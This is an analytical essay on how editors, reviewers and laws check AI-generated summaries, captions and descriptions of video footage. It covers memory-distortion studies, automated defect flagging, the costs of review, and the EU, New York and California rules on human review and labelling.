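Two MIT studies from 2024 had already linked AI to false memories. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn, Loftus and colleagues (2024) simulated witness interviews. Two hundred people watched a video of a crime. Some then answered questions, five of them misleading, from a survey, a chatbot with a fixed script or a chatbot that generated its own replies. A control group had no interview. The generative chatbot led to more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey, according to extracts from the study in *AI-Implanted False Memories*. The comparison with the survey suggests that the conversation caused more false memories than the misleading questions alone. An editor who discusses a clip with a chatbot may therefore be more likely to misremember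 it than one who reads a summary, although the experiment did not compare the two.

The other study, *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), used pictures. Clubic reports that 200 volunteers looked at 24 ordinary photographs of subjects such as a wedding or a race. After a break, some saw the pictures again with AI alterations, such as a changed facial expression or an added person, and in some cases as short videos. These volunteers reported up to twice as many false memories as the control group and were more confident in them. An editor who sees a recap after the original episode is also viewing a second version of the same events, but a misleading recap can consist entirely of authentic clips. Nobody seems to have tested whether a false order of real shots can replace the true one in memory.

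### Checking from memory and checking against the footage

The road-sign result is a reason to distrust any review in which a person watches the footage, reads the draft later and approves it from memory. Police reports come close to this because Draft One's default statement makes the officer's recollection the standard for the report. An officer who first reads that a driver ran a stop sign may then sincerely recall a stop sign. Eiger told The National that she worries about police departments using video summaries without rigorous testing (*AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says*, 2026). But an officer who was at the scene has far more to remember than someone who watched a 25-second animation, and may have taken notes. Sim and colleagues plan to study summaries of real police video next.

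Participants watched the clip in the first session and took the test in the second, without seeing the clip again. The result is therefore not evidence against review with the footage open, since anyone who replayed the clip and looked at the sign could have answered correctly regardless of what they remembered.

Centrum.cz argues that a reviewer who reads a faulty summary before returning to the recording may already remember it differently. This is a real risk if the reviewer replays only the passages that seem doubtful, because the reviewer picks those passages from memory. Someone who confidently remembers a handover will not replay the petition scene. The MIT volunteers' greater confidence in their false memories is worrying for this reason. A reviewer who replays the whole item doesn't rely on memory to choose passages, though the draft may still influence what the reviewer looks for.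 The next section discusses whether it helps to watch the footage before reading the draft.

The participants were also not professional reviewers, and they were asked to recall the clip, not to find faults in the text. An editor who knows in advance that a road sign could determine who was to blame will probably look at it more carefully the first time. Editors who read the draft minutes after watching should also be less easily misled by it, if the 1978 finding about timing applies to them. Neither advantage would help much with a detail that seemed unimportant during the first viewing, as a sign at the edge of a crash would to most people.

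Asking a colleague who also watched the footage is useful only if that colleague has not read the same draft. If two people remember the same wrong sign, both may have got it from the draft.

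## Which ways of checking work, and what they cost

A reviewer can catch an error only if it contradicts something the reviewer knows or can look up. For a draft about the library item, this varies considerably from person to person. The reporter saw the steward snatch the petition, and a colleague who wasn't there can play the footage. An editor on a busy desk may have only the draft, and viewers have only the published version.

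| Reviewer | Can compare the draft with | Well placed to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter who made the item | Memory, notes, footage | Wrong actions and names, a missing main point | Details never noticed or since misremembered |
| Colleague with the footage open | Pictures and sound | Misreadings, inventions and, after watching all of it, omissions | Wrong dates and identities that the footage cannot settle |
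| Editor with only the draft | General knowledge | Contradictions, absurdities, clumsy wording | Plausible errors and most omissions |
| Audience | Whatever some of them happen to know | Errors about familiar events | Errors about anything they did not witness |

In September 2023 VG, Norway's largest newspaper, published an AI summary claiming that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. He had only posed as a Viking for a photographer, and the model had misinterpreted a word, according to *Tεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026) in the Greek business publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. The reporter who wrote the article would have rejected the summary at a glance, while an editor with only the summary might have been suspicious but would have had to open the article to be sure. *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* (Trattner, 2026) reports that an editor now reads every summary.

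Reporters who know the story can still miss errors. *Sacramento Bee* reporters approved a sentence that an editor later removed. A reporter's memory can also shift after reading a faulty draft. But unlike an editor who has only the draft, a reporter starts with an account of events that didn't come from the software.

Blind viewers have the least to check an audio description against, because the soundtrack seldom confirms or contradicts it. Crowd noise, for example, can sound the same whether a woman hands over her petition or a steward snatches it. Some errors do clash with the sound, as when the narration says a character leaves the room but the character keeps talking at the same volume. A listener could ask another AI tool about the scene, but its description may contain the same mistake. Someone who can see the picture therefore has to check the description before release.

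### Seconds for a summary, an hour for footage

Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations what their human checks cost. Two of them, Schibsted Media and its newspaper Bergens Tidende, help fund the research centre he directs, and he is preparing a grant application with the third, the small local paper Fjell-Ljom. None of the three had measured this cost, so what follows is based on estimates for checking text.

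Schibsted also owns VG, where a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before a journalist sees them. In October 2026, across all the newsrooms that use this system, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts. This rate is weak evidence of what share of errors it caught, because some rejected attempts may have been fine and some accepted ones wrong.

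At Bergens Tidende, AI writes a short version of each finished story. The paper's development editor estimates that the reporter can check it in anything from a few seconds to about two minutes, and that an editor then spends one or two minutes more. A reporter who wrote the same text unaided would need three to five minutes. The time saved per story is

$$S = w - r - e - pf$$

where w is the time to write by hand, r the reporter's check, e the editor's check, p the share of summaries that need a fix and f the time each fix takes. The table leaves out fixes.

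| Minutes per story | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Reporter's check | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Editor's check | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Saving | 3.9 | 1.5 | −1 |

The development editor guesses that one summary in ten needs a fix. If each fix took as long as writing a new summary, fixes would add an average of 0.4 minutes per summary, and the middle estimate of the time saved would fall to 1.1 minutes. The newspaper's reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day, so the whole newsroom would save about 20 minutes a day. With these middle figures, the saving disappears once the reporter's check takes 2.1 minutes. If the editor would have read a human-written summary anyway, the editor's time doesn't count, and the saving disappears only once the reporter's check takes 3.6 minutes.

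A reviewer who did not write the story reaches that limit quickly. Reading an 800-word article at 240 words a minute takes over three minutes, before any comparison with the summary. Trattner contrasts the newspaper with a survey of 1,150 US employees, who said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. Those times are self-reported and concern longer documents, but the employees checking them often had to work out what a right answer would look like.

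As far as Bergens Tidende knows, it has never published a critical mistake in an AI summary checked by the writer of the original text. Its development editor wrote that the usual faults are clumsy grammar or a missing main point, and "almost never hallucinations". A colleague at Schibsted, speaking of AI-generated content in general, called hallucinations "surprisingly common". Summarising a text that the checker has just written is about the easiest case, so it would be rash to expect the same results with footage.

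Footage also takes longer to check than an article because reviewers can't skim it. Suppose someone needs ten minutes to write a summary of an hour of footage, or three minutes to check an AI draft. If they watch the full hour first, the two jobs take 70 and 63 minutes, so the draft saves only 10% of the time. Skipping the footage would save far more, but the reviewer would then have little chance of noticing what the draft leaves out. Playing the footage at double speed halves the viewing time, but an event that lasted 0.4 seconds is then on screen for only 0.2.

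### Software that flags and people who decide

Software can reduce the work of checking by pointing reviewers to likely errors. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, describe such a system at the advertising company Anoki, which generates 15-second product ads. Because the pictures are AI-generated, reviewers compare them with catalogue photographs instead of source footage. The task is otherwise similar to checking a description against video, because the reviewer has to notice when a moving picture doesn't match a reference, for example when a suitcase wheel is in the wrong place.

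Reviewers answer six questions about each ad, covering the product, scene quality, pronunciation, script, sound and captions. For each question, an AI "judge" looks for defects and lists its findings beside the relevant scene or line. The reviewer must accept or reject every finding and can add others. Five employees reviewed 120 ads (562 scenes) this way. Later, two reviewers checked 60 of those ads without seeing the findings.

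Most of an ad's reviewers marked the product wrong in 58% of scenes when the findings were on screen. The two reviewers who worked with the findings hidden marked it wrong in an average of 26% of scenes. One of them saw the ads in both conditions, two weeks apart, and marked the product wrong in 57% of scenes with the findings and 19% without.

Some of the extra marks may come from reviewers agreeing with false flags, and nobody had labelled these scenes independently, so the result does not show that people miss half the defects until software points them out. A separate set of labels, made by people who had not seen the judges' output, gives a better idea of how accurate the judges are.

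| Judge | Defects it flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 26 of 29 | 26 of 56 |
| Pronunciation | 28 of 43 | 28 of 90 |
| Caption placement | 15 of 39 | 15 of 130 |
| Caption relevance | 4 of 11 | 4 of 51 |

The product judge missed only three of the 29 defects, but more than half its flags were false. Agarwaal and colleagues chose this balance because a missed defect can reach customers, while a false flag takes one click to reject. With a stricter setting, 71% of the flags would have been correct, but the judge would have caught only 15 defects. They also designed the judge using the labels they tested it on, so its score is somewhat inflated.

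Reviewers accepted 75% of the product judge's findings, although only 46% of its flags were correct according to the independent labels. The reviewed ads probably had more defects, which would make more of the flags correct, but the researchers say they cannot tell how much of the acceptance was over-trust. However, reviewers rejected 153 of the pronunciation judge's 187 flags.

A false flag may take one click, but the findings lengthened the review. The median review took 4.1 minutes per ad with findings and 2.9 without, which would cost about $1.40 and $1.00 at $20 an hour. The longer time is 16 times the length of the ad, and at that ratio the two-minute library item would take over half an hour, though reviewers wouldn't need to check product colours in a news item. Extra time alone didn't make up for the missing findings. Reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes without findings marked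 only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the majority on the same ads.

Attention also differed between reviews with and without findings. Without findings, one reviewer marked the product wrong on 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, while the typical review time fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With findings, the same reviewer's marks showed no such decline. The other reviewer also sped up but marked about as many scenes at the end as at the start. The evidence is thin because only one of the two reviewers seemed to tire, but a newsroom that checks dozens of similar summaries a day could look for the same pattern in its own logs.

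The judges were worst at catching script problems. Reviewers marked a script problem in 88 reviews, and in 60 of those the script judge had passed the ad. If the company had let people skip the script question whenever the judge found nothing, those 60 reviews would not have included it. The portal therefore asks every question about every ad. An editor who opens only the flagged passages of a video summary is relying on the software in the same way. The software is probably even more likely to miss omissions, because a judge can only flag something that is in the draft.

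### What near-perfect captions cost

In April 2026, Cen and colleagues used one of the more expensive methods to try to produce captions with no errors. After the labelling, drafting and critique described earlier, the model rewrites the caption, and a trained annotator corrects it until it is right. A second person checks every result, and managers inspect a random sample of the reviewers' work.

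Checking a caption takes 15 minutes for a clip of about six seconds, or 150 times the clip's length. This figure probably excludes labelling, which happens on a separate platform. Untrained workers who wrote captions from scratch also took 15 minutes, but their captions had about 110 words, compared with 405 for the checked ones, and contained more mistakes. Checking therefore produced longer and better captions but saved no time per clip.

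Annotators get a base of $30 for ten clips, about a minute of footage, and their reviewers get a base of $15. If the reviewer finds many mistakes, the annotator's pay falls and the reviewer's rises, though their combined pay always seems to be $50. This gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking for mistakes, which an editor who receives good drafts every day may lack. New annotators also need six weeks to three months of paid training, which is the largest single cost.

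Cen and colleagues report that one critique settled 95% of captions. Descriptions of position took the most rounds, because "left" can mean the subject's left or the left of the frame. The second check evidently found many problems. A model trained on the unchecked critiques picked the better of two captions 73.1% of the time, compared with 89.8% for one trained on the checked critiques. But the team rated its own finished captions 5 out of 5, so there is no independent count of errors both people missed.

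Their audit of older collections suggests what errors reviewers can miss with less oversight. For one, PE-Video, 200 annotators corrected captions that a model had drafted, and its makers describe no second check. Errors remained, including left hands described as right hands and a green sheet of paper described as a device with a green screen.

The team also tried replacing the human critics with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models trained on its critiques picked the better caption 62.0% of the time when Gemini had watched the clip. When Gemini was given only the caption and told to imagine the clip, the figure was 44.5%, below the 50% that guessing would give. An editor who is free to say "I can't tell" will do less damage than Gemini did here, but anyone can write a detailed and convincing critique of a draft without seeing the source.

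### When a second check adds little

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, it seems that together they should miss 20% of 20%, which is 4%. The general rule is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{A misses}) \times P(\text{B misses} \mid \text{A missed})$$

The second term is 20% only if the errors A missed are no harder for B than any others. Usually they are harder, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose a batch of drafts contains 80 easy errors, of which each reviewer misses 5%, and 20 hard ones, of which each misses 80%. Each reviewer alone misses 4 easy errors and 16 hard ones, which is still 20%. About 13 of the 100 errors get past both, over three times the 4 expected from multiplying 20% by 20%. A third reviewer of the same kind would reduce that to about 10.

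Sharing a draft makes two editors more likely to miss the same error. If the footage shows the steward snatching a petition but the draft says "She hands the petition to the steward", both editors start with the idea of a handover, and the draft has no mention of the snatch for them to question. In the describer study, most people who worked from a draft left out the baking powder, which nearly everyone writing from scratch had noticed.

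Showing reviewers the same flags also makes their judgments less independent of one another. One of Anoki's scripts called a suitcase "unbreakable" when its listing said only that it was tough and scratch-resistant. All three reviewers marked the line by accepting the judge's finding, so their marks, as Agarwaal and colleagues point out, are not independent of the judge. Of the seven script lines the judge had flagged, the reviewer who saw the same ads twice marked all seven when the judge's findings were on screen and one when they were hidden.

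Reviewers rarely agreed on problems that the software judge had not flagged. On scenes that more than one person saw, 26 of the 29 unflagged product problems were marked by only one reviewer, compared with 30 of the 260 flagged ones. Either the unflagged problems were hard to see or some of those lone marks were mistakes. Either way, much of the agreement on flagged scenes was due to the flag.

Similar models can share errors too. If two models receive the same one frame a second, both miss the frames in between, and if they learned from similar footage, both may infer a handover. Direct evidence on video is scarce, but Anoki's pronunciation test offers a parallel, because its judge needs a transcript that preserves the narrator's mistakes. On lines with a mispronunciation, two recent transcription models, from Google and ElevenLabs, wrote exactly what the script said 30% and 46% of the time,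 while an older-style system from Microsoft did so 6% of the time. A checker that fills in the expected word will miss the mispronunciation. The earlier finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro reported fewer defects in its own captions than in other models' also suggests that shared errors can go unnoticed.

The 4% figure assumes that the second reviewer examines everything. If the second reviewer looks only at what the first has flagged, an error survives when either of them misses it. If each catches 80% of the errors they see, together they catch 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, and 36% survive, compared with 20% for one reviewer working alone.

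Some publishers are planning long chains of automatic checks. Tobitt reports in *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* that the Belgian group has experimented with AI agents that write, edit, fact-check and legally check routine news before a person reviews it. Mediahuis's head of AI strategy called the results "very encouraging". How useful the chain is depends on what each agent looks at. A fact-checking agent that opens the original parliamentary record adds more than one that rereads the writing agent's text.

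A check that takes little effort can still be quite independent if it works differently from the model. At Fjell-Ljom, a model summarising the minutes of a meeting returned quotations several times, although the minutes contained none. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, Vold (2026) and her co-author write that the editors reduced the problem by having the model check the quotations in its own answer. They also prefer fixed rules to generative AI wherever rules will do. Rules suit quotations well because ordinary software can search a transcript for the exact words, regardless of what a politician would probably say. The search will still pass a false quotation if the transcript is wrong.

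### Where to spend the time

Linking each claim to a time in the footage lets an editor check quickly for misreadings. If a summary of an hour of footage contains ten claims and each link opens a 30-second passage, the editor can play all ten in five minutes. For an assembled video, the link should lead to the original recording and its date, so the editor hears the library reporter say the pictures of the children are old.

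The other 55 minutes remain unwatched, and the missing event may be in them. The links show which stretches of the recording no sentence draws on, so an editor could play those at high speed, starting with any that are loud or busy. But the model also produces the links, and they may be wrong. Every sentence in the ActivityNet Captions collection is tied to a start and end time, and Cen and colleagues still found invented details and merged events in it. A link also helps only if someone plays the footage, and the *New York Times* reporter had a link to the speech but did not play it.

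Watching the footage before reading the draft lets the reviewer form a view of it without relying on the draft's wording. This takes the full running time, which is two minutes for the library item. Watching first is not enough, however. Participants in the road-sign experiment had watched the clip first, and many of those who then read about the wrong sign still chose it. The reviewer should also write down a few points before opening the draft, for instance "leader promises library open this year; steward snatches petition; last shot is archive". The draft cannot change these notes, and any point missing from the draft is a possible omission. The evidence for this order is indirect, since it comes from Cen and colleagues' practice of labelling first and from the describers who worked without a draft.

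Few newsrooms can afford to check everything this way, so they have to choose which drafts to check. The expected benefit of a check is roughly p × c × H, where p is the chance of a serious error, c the catch rate and H the harm if the error gets out. In an invented example, two drafts each need a 15-minute check that costs £5 and catches 80% of serious errors. One covers a flower show and has a 10% chance of an error that would do £20 of harm, so checking it is worth £1.60. The other is a court report with a 5% chance of an error that would do £5,000 of harm. Checking it is worth £200, so it comes first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

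Large newsrooms already apply versions of this. *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) compares the published policies of three. Reuters has journalists verify all AI-generated content before publication. The BBC uses AI for specific low-risk tasks and still requires human review. The *Guardian* confines it to support work such as transcription, document analysis and alt text, the written descriptions of images for people who use screen readers. Readers of alt text often can't see the image, so they are unlikely to notice an error, even though the task seems low-risk. An estimate of harm should account for whether anyone further along can catch the mistake.

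Choosing which drafts to check by risk can miss errors, because it relies on someone's guess about which drafts are dangerous. Checking a random sample of the rest guards against a bad guess. An editor who checks one in ten low-risk drafts and catches 80% of the errors in them stops only 8% of all errors in low-risk drafts, but the sample shows how often those drafts are wrong. If the error rate for a type of footage turns out to be high, the newsroom can stop treating it as low-risk. Vold and her co-author, who have tried AI on hundreds of stories, say Fjell-Ljom still lacks a fixed set of test cases to rerun whenever it changes a model or a prompt, and they plan to build one next.

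## Whether human review should be required, and who answers for errors

The argument for compulsory human review has four premises:

1. AI systems that describe or assemble footage make consequential errors.
2. A reviewer will find enough of those errors to be worth the cost.
3. No cheaper check does as well.
4. Somebody must answer for what a publisher releases.

Premises 1 to 3 support review as a way to stop errors. Premise 4 concerns blame and redress, which matter even if reviewers catch very few errors.

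### Review as a way to stop errors

Hardly anyone denies that these systems sometimes make serious errors, but a critic of mandatory review can object that most of their errors are small and that people make serious ones too, as the makers of the *Panorama* documentary did. A rule that applies only to AI therefore needs a reason beyond accuracy. One reason is that a reporter who summarizes footage has usually watched it, but if software writes the summary, perhaps nobody has. This justifies requiring human review only if the reviewer plays the footage.

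Critics can also object that such a rule would cover too much. The New York State Senate's bill, the *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025), defines news media to include weather, traffic, sport and entertainment programming, so it could apply to a flower show or a drama series recap. Supporters can reply that nobody knows in advance which drafts contain serious errors. The false claim that someone had shot Erling Haaland came from an article about a footballer posing for a photographer, which few editors would have marked as risky.

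The premise about reviewers finding enough errors is the weakest of the four. Nearly all the novice describers missed the wrong folding angle in the origami video, and the *New York Times* printed an invented quotation despite its policy of editorial review. Supporters can answer that "enough" need not mean "most". A check pays for itself if

$$c > \frac{k}{pH}$$

where c is the catch rate, k the cost of the check, p the chance of a serious error and H the harm it would do. For the earlier example of a court report, with a £5 check, a 5% chance of an error and £5,000 of harm, any catch rate above 2% is worth paying for.

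That calculation assumes the publisher would release the draft anyway. A weak check can do harm if a publisher relies on it to justify using AI for work that a person would otherwise have done. Suppose an AI system summarises 100 court hearings and makes serious errors in five. The reviewer catches one, so four reach the public. If reporters would have made a serious error in only one summary, the public receives three more faulty summaries than it would have without the AI, even though the review caught one.

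Automated checks are the main challenge to the claim that nothing cheaper than human review works as well. Software will probably check exact quotations better than a tired editor, but people still had to sort the false flags at the advertising company Anoki, and software that examines only the draft cannot flag what the draft leaves out. A label costs even less, but it hardly protected readers in the road-sign experiment. Waiting for complaints works only if some of the audience know the footage. The claim is therefore false for exact quotations and other narrow matters that software can look up, but much stronger for omissions and misleading sequences, which usually only someone who knows the footage will notice.

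### Responsibility is not detection

A publisher can be held responsible for an error even if nobody reviewed the item, just as a manufacturer may owe compensation for a faulty kettle that nobody inspected. One alternative to compulsory review is therefore to make publishers pay for the harm their errors cause and let them decide which checks are worthwhile.

Making publishers pay for errors can replace compulsory review only if the errors are discovered. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI audio description of a first-aid video has a 10% chance (p) of a serious error, that a reviewer would catch 80% (c) of such errors, and that a published error does £5,000 of harm (H). Checking the description then saves the public an average of p × c × H, or £400. If listeners discover only one in 50 published errors (d), and the publisher pays in full for each of those, the check saves the publisher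 p × c × d × H, or £8. The publisher would therefore skip the check if it cost £20. A court could correct the incentive by awarding 50 times the harm whenever an error was discovered, but few publishers or courts would accept that. The example suggests that the case for compulsory review is stronger where the audience is least able to notice errors, as with audio description.

The responsibility premise can also hold when reviewers catch almost nothing. Suppose an editor signs off the draft that says "She hands the petition to the steward." The signature tells an angry viewer whom to ring. It doesn't show whether the editor played the scene, and it may even be weak evidence that the editor did not. If an editor who plays the footage approves 90% of drafts unchanged, and an editor who never opens it approves them all, then

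$$\frac{P(\text{approved unchanged} \mid \text{played})}{P(\text{approved unchanged} \mid \text{not played})} = \frac{0.9}{1} = 0.9$$

If the ratio were 1, approval would be no evidence of whether the editor looked. A ratio below 1 makes approval slight evidence that the editor did not look.

An employer who wants evidence that an editor checked the AI's draft against the footage has to ask for something that is hard to supply without watching it. For example, the editor could record the second at which a petition leaves a woman's hand, or name one event that the draft omits. A playback log is easier to collect, but it doesn't show that the editor watched the footage.

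Holding people responsible for errors does more to prevent them when those people can stop a release or pay for more review time. A reviewer with two minutes to approve a summary of an hour's footage has no real chance of finding an omission, and the reviewer's signature protects the manager who set the limit from blame. At the *Washington Post*, testers reported the podcast's faults and the product team recommended a release anyway, so it would make little sense to blame the testers.

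### Four positions

Some people want a person to review everything AI produces. The sponsors of the New York bill, Senator Patricia Fahy and Assemblywoman Nily Rozic, originally proposed that an employee with editorial control review every AI-made news story, image or recording before publication, as the New York State Senate announced. Unions representing writers, actors, directors and journalists backed the bill, according to TheWrap's *WGA, SAG-AFTRA, NewsGuild and DGA Endorse New York State Legislation* (2026). Reuters already has its journalists verify all AI-generated content. A rule like this spares editors from guessing which drafts are dangerous, but it can leave them too little time for each one. An editor with eight hours and 240 drafts has two minutes per draft. If every draft describes a two-minute item, playing the footage leaves no time to read the draft. In practice the editor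 would read the drafts and skip the footage, which is a weaker review than the rule was meant to guarantee.

Others would concentrate review on the riskiest material. European Union law comes closest to this position, because its rule on AI-written text applies only to text on matters of public interest. The same editor would have 12 minutes per draft if there were 40 to review instead of 240, but someone would still have to guess which drafts were riskiest.

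It is harder to find a named person who defends leaving routine items entirely to automated checks. Mediahuis and VG both have a person review items after the automated checks, and Trattner writes that at VG the people who answer for the story "still go last". The case for full automation is strongest when an item can be checked against a reliable record. For example, software can compare the score in a football caption with the league's results, and a person might only add delay. There is no such record for checking a description of who snatched something from whom at a council meeting.

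Bergens Tidende does not, for now, let AI write its stories, only shorten finished ones. A ban like this doesn't depend on how well reviewers catch errors. It does little harm if a reporter would have done the work anyway, but more if nobody would have. Many online videos have no audio description, and a ban on AI drafts would leave most of them without it. A blind viewer might reasonably prefer a description with some errors, provided that someone had checked any instructions that could hurt people if they were wrong.

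### What the rules ask of a reviewer

The rules below differ in whether they require a person to look, and in how closely.

| Rule | What it requires | Does it require comparison with the source? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(4), on text | A label on public-interest text, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility | Not expressly, but a superficial check is not enough |
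| New York news bill, first version | Review by a worker who can approve, deny or modify | No |
| New York news bill, as passed | A label | No, and it requires no review |
| California law on police reports | A disclosure, and an officer's signature that the facts are true | No, but the agency must keep the first AI draft |
| Bergens Tidende's practice for summaries | A check by the reporter, then by an editor | Not expressly, but the reporter wrote the source text |

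### Europe's exemption for reviewed text

Under an EU rule, an organisation that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must say that AI generated it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 50* makes an exception if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule therefore does not require review, because a publisher can label the text instead.

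The European Commission's fairly demanding standard for review requires someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement to deliberately examine the substance. Correcting spelling or grammar does not count. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has real authority to approve, change or reject the text on grounds of substance, which includes checking facts and sources. Reed Smith's *Always read the label* advises that a quick check would not be enough.

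An editor could arguably meet this standard without opening the footage. An editor who knows the council well could read the library draft, consider each claim and approve "hands" because the sentence fits everything they know. A cautious publisher might take the reference to checking facts as a reason to play the recording, but the definition does not tell reviewers to compare a summary with it. Once the editor approves the text, readers see no AI label. The exemption serves readers well only if the review catches more errors than they would have questioned had they seen a label.

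The exemption covers text but not synthetic video, so a publisher must label a deepfake even after careful editing. The Commission defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated pictures, sound or video that resemble real or plausible people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For obviously artistic, satirical or fictional works, the publisher can disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

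If a station generated pictures of the steward snatching the petition, it would have to label them even if they matched what happened. The definition may not cover a misleading cut of authentic clips, such as one that puts the council leader's promise after the snatch. The rule would apply to that cut only if selecting and ordering the clips counted as manipulation. If it did not, the law could require a label on an accurate reconstruction while letting a false account run without one. Audio description of a drama probably also falls outside the rule on text, because it is not meant to inform the public about matters of public interest.

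Responsibility under these rules falls mainly on organisations. If journalists use an AI system under their employer's control, the employer is the "deployer" and must comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcing. To check a claim that someone reviewed a text, an authority would need a record of the review, because the published text looks the same whether or not anyone reviewed it.

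Two documents give guidance on the rule. The European Commission announced the final code of practice on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Independent experts wrote the code, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). The code is voluntary, but organisations that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while others may face more requests for information. The European Commission's guidelines (2026) followed in July and include a section on the exemption for reviewed text.

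### New York drops the review requirement

The first version of New York's FAIR News Act, from July 2025, would have gone further than the EU by making review compulsory. It covered audio and pictures as well as text, and required the reviewer to have authority to "approve, deny, or modify" what the system had produced. That would have protected reviewers from having to sign off on decisions they could not change. But the bill did not say what they should examine, so an editor who read a recap script without watching the series would have complied.

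Legislators removed this section. The final text, published by the New York State Senate, requires a conspicuous label on news content that generative AI "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created". A court could impose a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, and could order a publisher to stop. Unlike in the EU, human review does not remove the need for a label.

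The bill exempts content eligible for copyright registration. US copyright protects only human authorship, so the exemption probably favours text that a person has substantially rewritten. An editor who checked an AI summary against the footage, found it accurate and left it unchanged would still have to label it, but one who rewrote it without watching the footage might not.

The bill passed the Senate by 53 votes to 7 and the Assembly by 130 to 1, according to the Post-Journal's *FAIR News Act heads to Hochul for signature* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until 31 December 2026 to sign or veto it, as the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *New York’s FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (2026) explains. Large majorities are a poor guide to her decision, since in November she vetoed another bill, which had also passed almost unanimously and would have made AI platforms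 warn users about inaccurate output. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) quotes her objection to its "one-size-fits-all approach".

Any law requiring human review would raise the same dispute as the news bill. Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that newsrooms can change their AI guidelines at will and that nobody can enforce them. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press replied that a compulsory label makes a newsroom take the government's side in a public controversy, and that court orders against publishers invite political abuse. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) adds that the burden would fall hardest on the smallest outlets.

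Rottman's concern about state power applies more strongly to compulsory review than to labels. An official can see whether a page has a label, but would have to examine drafts, playback logs and perhaps unpublished footage to find out whether an editor had checked the page. Many journalists who favour careful review would refuse to hand over such material.

### Politico's contract

A contract can require human review without giving the state the power to do so. Politico's agreement with its journalists required management to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools and to have people oversee them. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that the company had broken both terms (NABET-CWA, *NewsGuild-CWA Journalists Win Historic Victory Against AI Misuse*). One of the tools, Live Summaries, had covered the 2024 Democratic National Convention and the vice-presidential debate. According to the union,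 its summaries went onto the homepage without human editing (Ponsford, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*, 2025). The other tool produced policy reports for subscribers (NewsGuild, *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections*, 2025).

In May 2026 the NewsGuild announced that Politico had agreed to shut down the report tool and not to revive Live Summaries. The union was a party to the case, so its description of the summaries as full of errors calls for some caution. The ruling gives journalists a way to challenge AI output that nobody edits. It offers less guidance on the harder question of how closely an editor has to check that output, because the dispute was over a tool that had no editor. The union would have had a more difficult case to make if someone at Politico had approved each summary after reading it for a few seconds,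 without replaying the debate.

### California keeps the first draft

California's rule on police reports written with AI relies on an officer's signature but also preserves evidence of how reliable the signature was. *Penal Code section 13663*, as published by Public.Law, requires every law enforcement agency to have a policy on reports that AI writes wholly or partly. Each report must name the program and state that AI helped write it. According to the California Legislature, the officer's signature verifies that the officer reviewed the contents and that the facts are true and correct.

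This has officers vouch for more than they do under the default statement in Axon's Draft One, which refers only to their recollection. But it includes no instruction to play the recording, so an officer whose memory the draft has altered could sign a false report in good faith.

The agency must also keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* defines a first draft as the initial narrative that AI alone produced. The software must also record who used it, who made changes and which footage it drew on, according to LCW's *SB 524 Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports*. An AI draft does not count as the officer's own statement, so the officer answers for the signed version.

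These records would let an auditor measure a catch rate, which few newsrooms can do. The auditor could compare a random sample of first drafts with the recordings, list the errors, and check which ones remain in the signed reports. If 50 drafts contained 40 errors and 30 of them remained, the officers' catch rate would be 25%, even though they had signed all 50 reports as correct. The auditor would need to ask the officer about some apparent errors, because the officer may have seen something the camera missed. A newsroom could keep the same records voluntarily by saving each AI draft with the published version and a link to the original footage.
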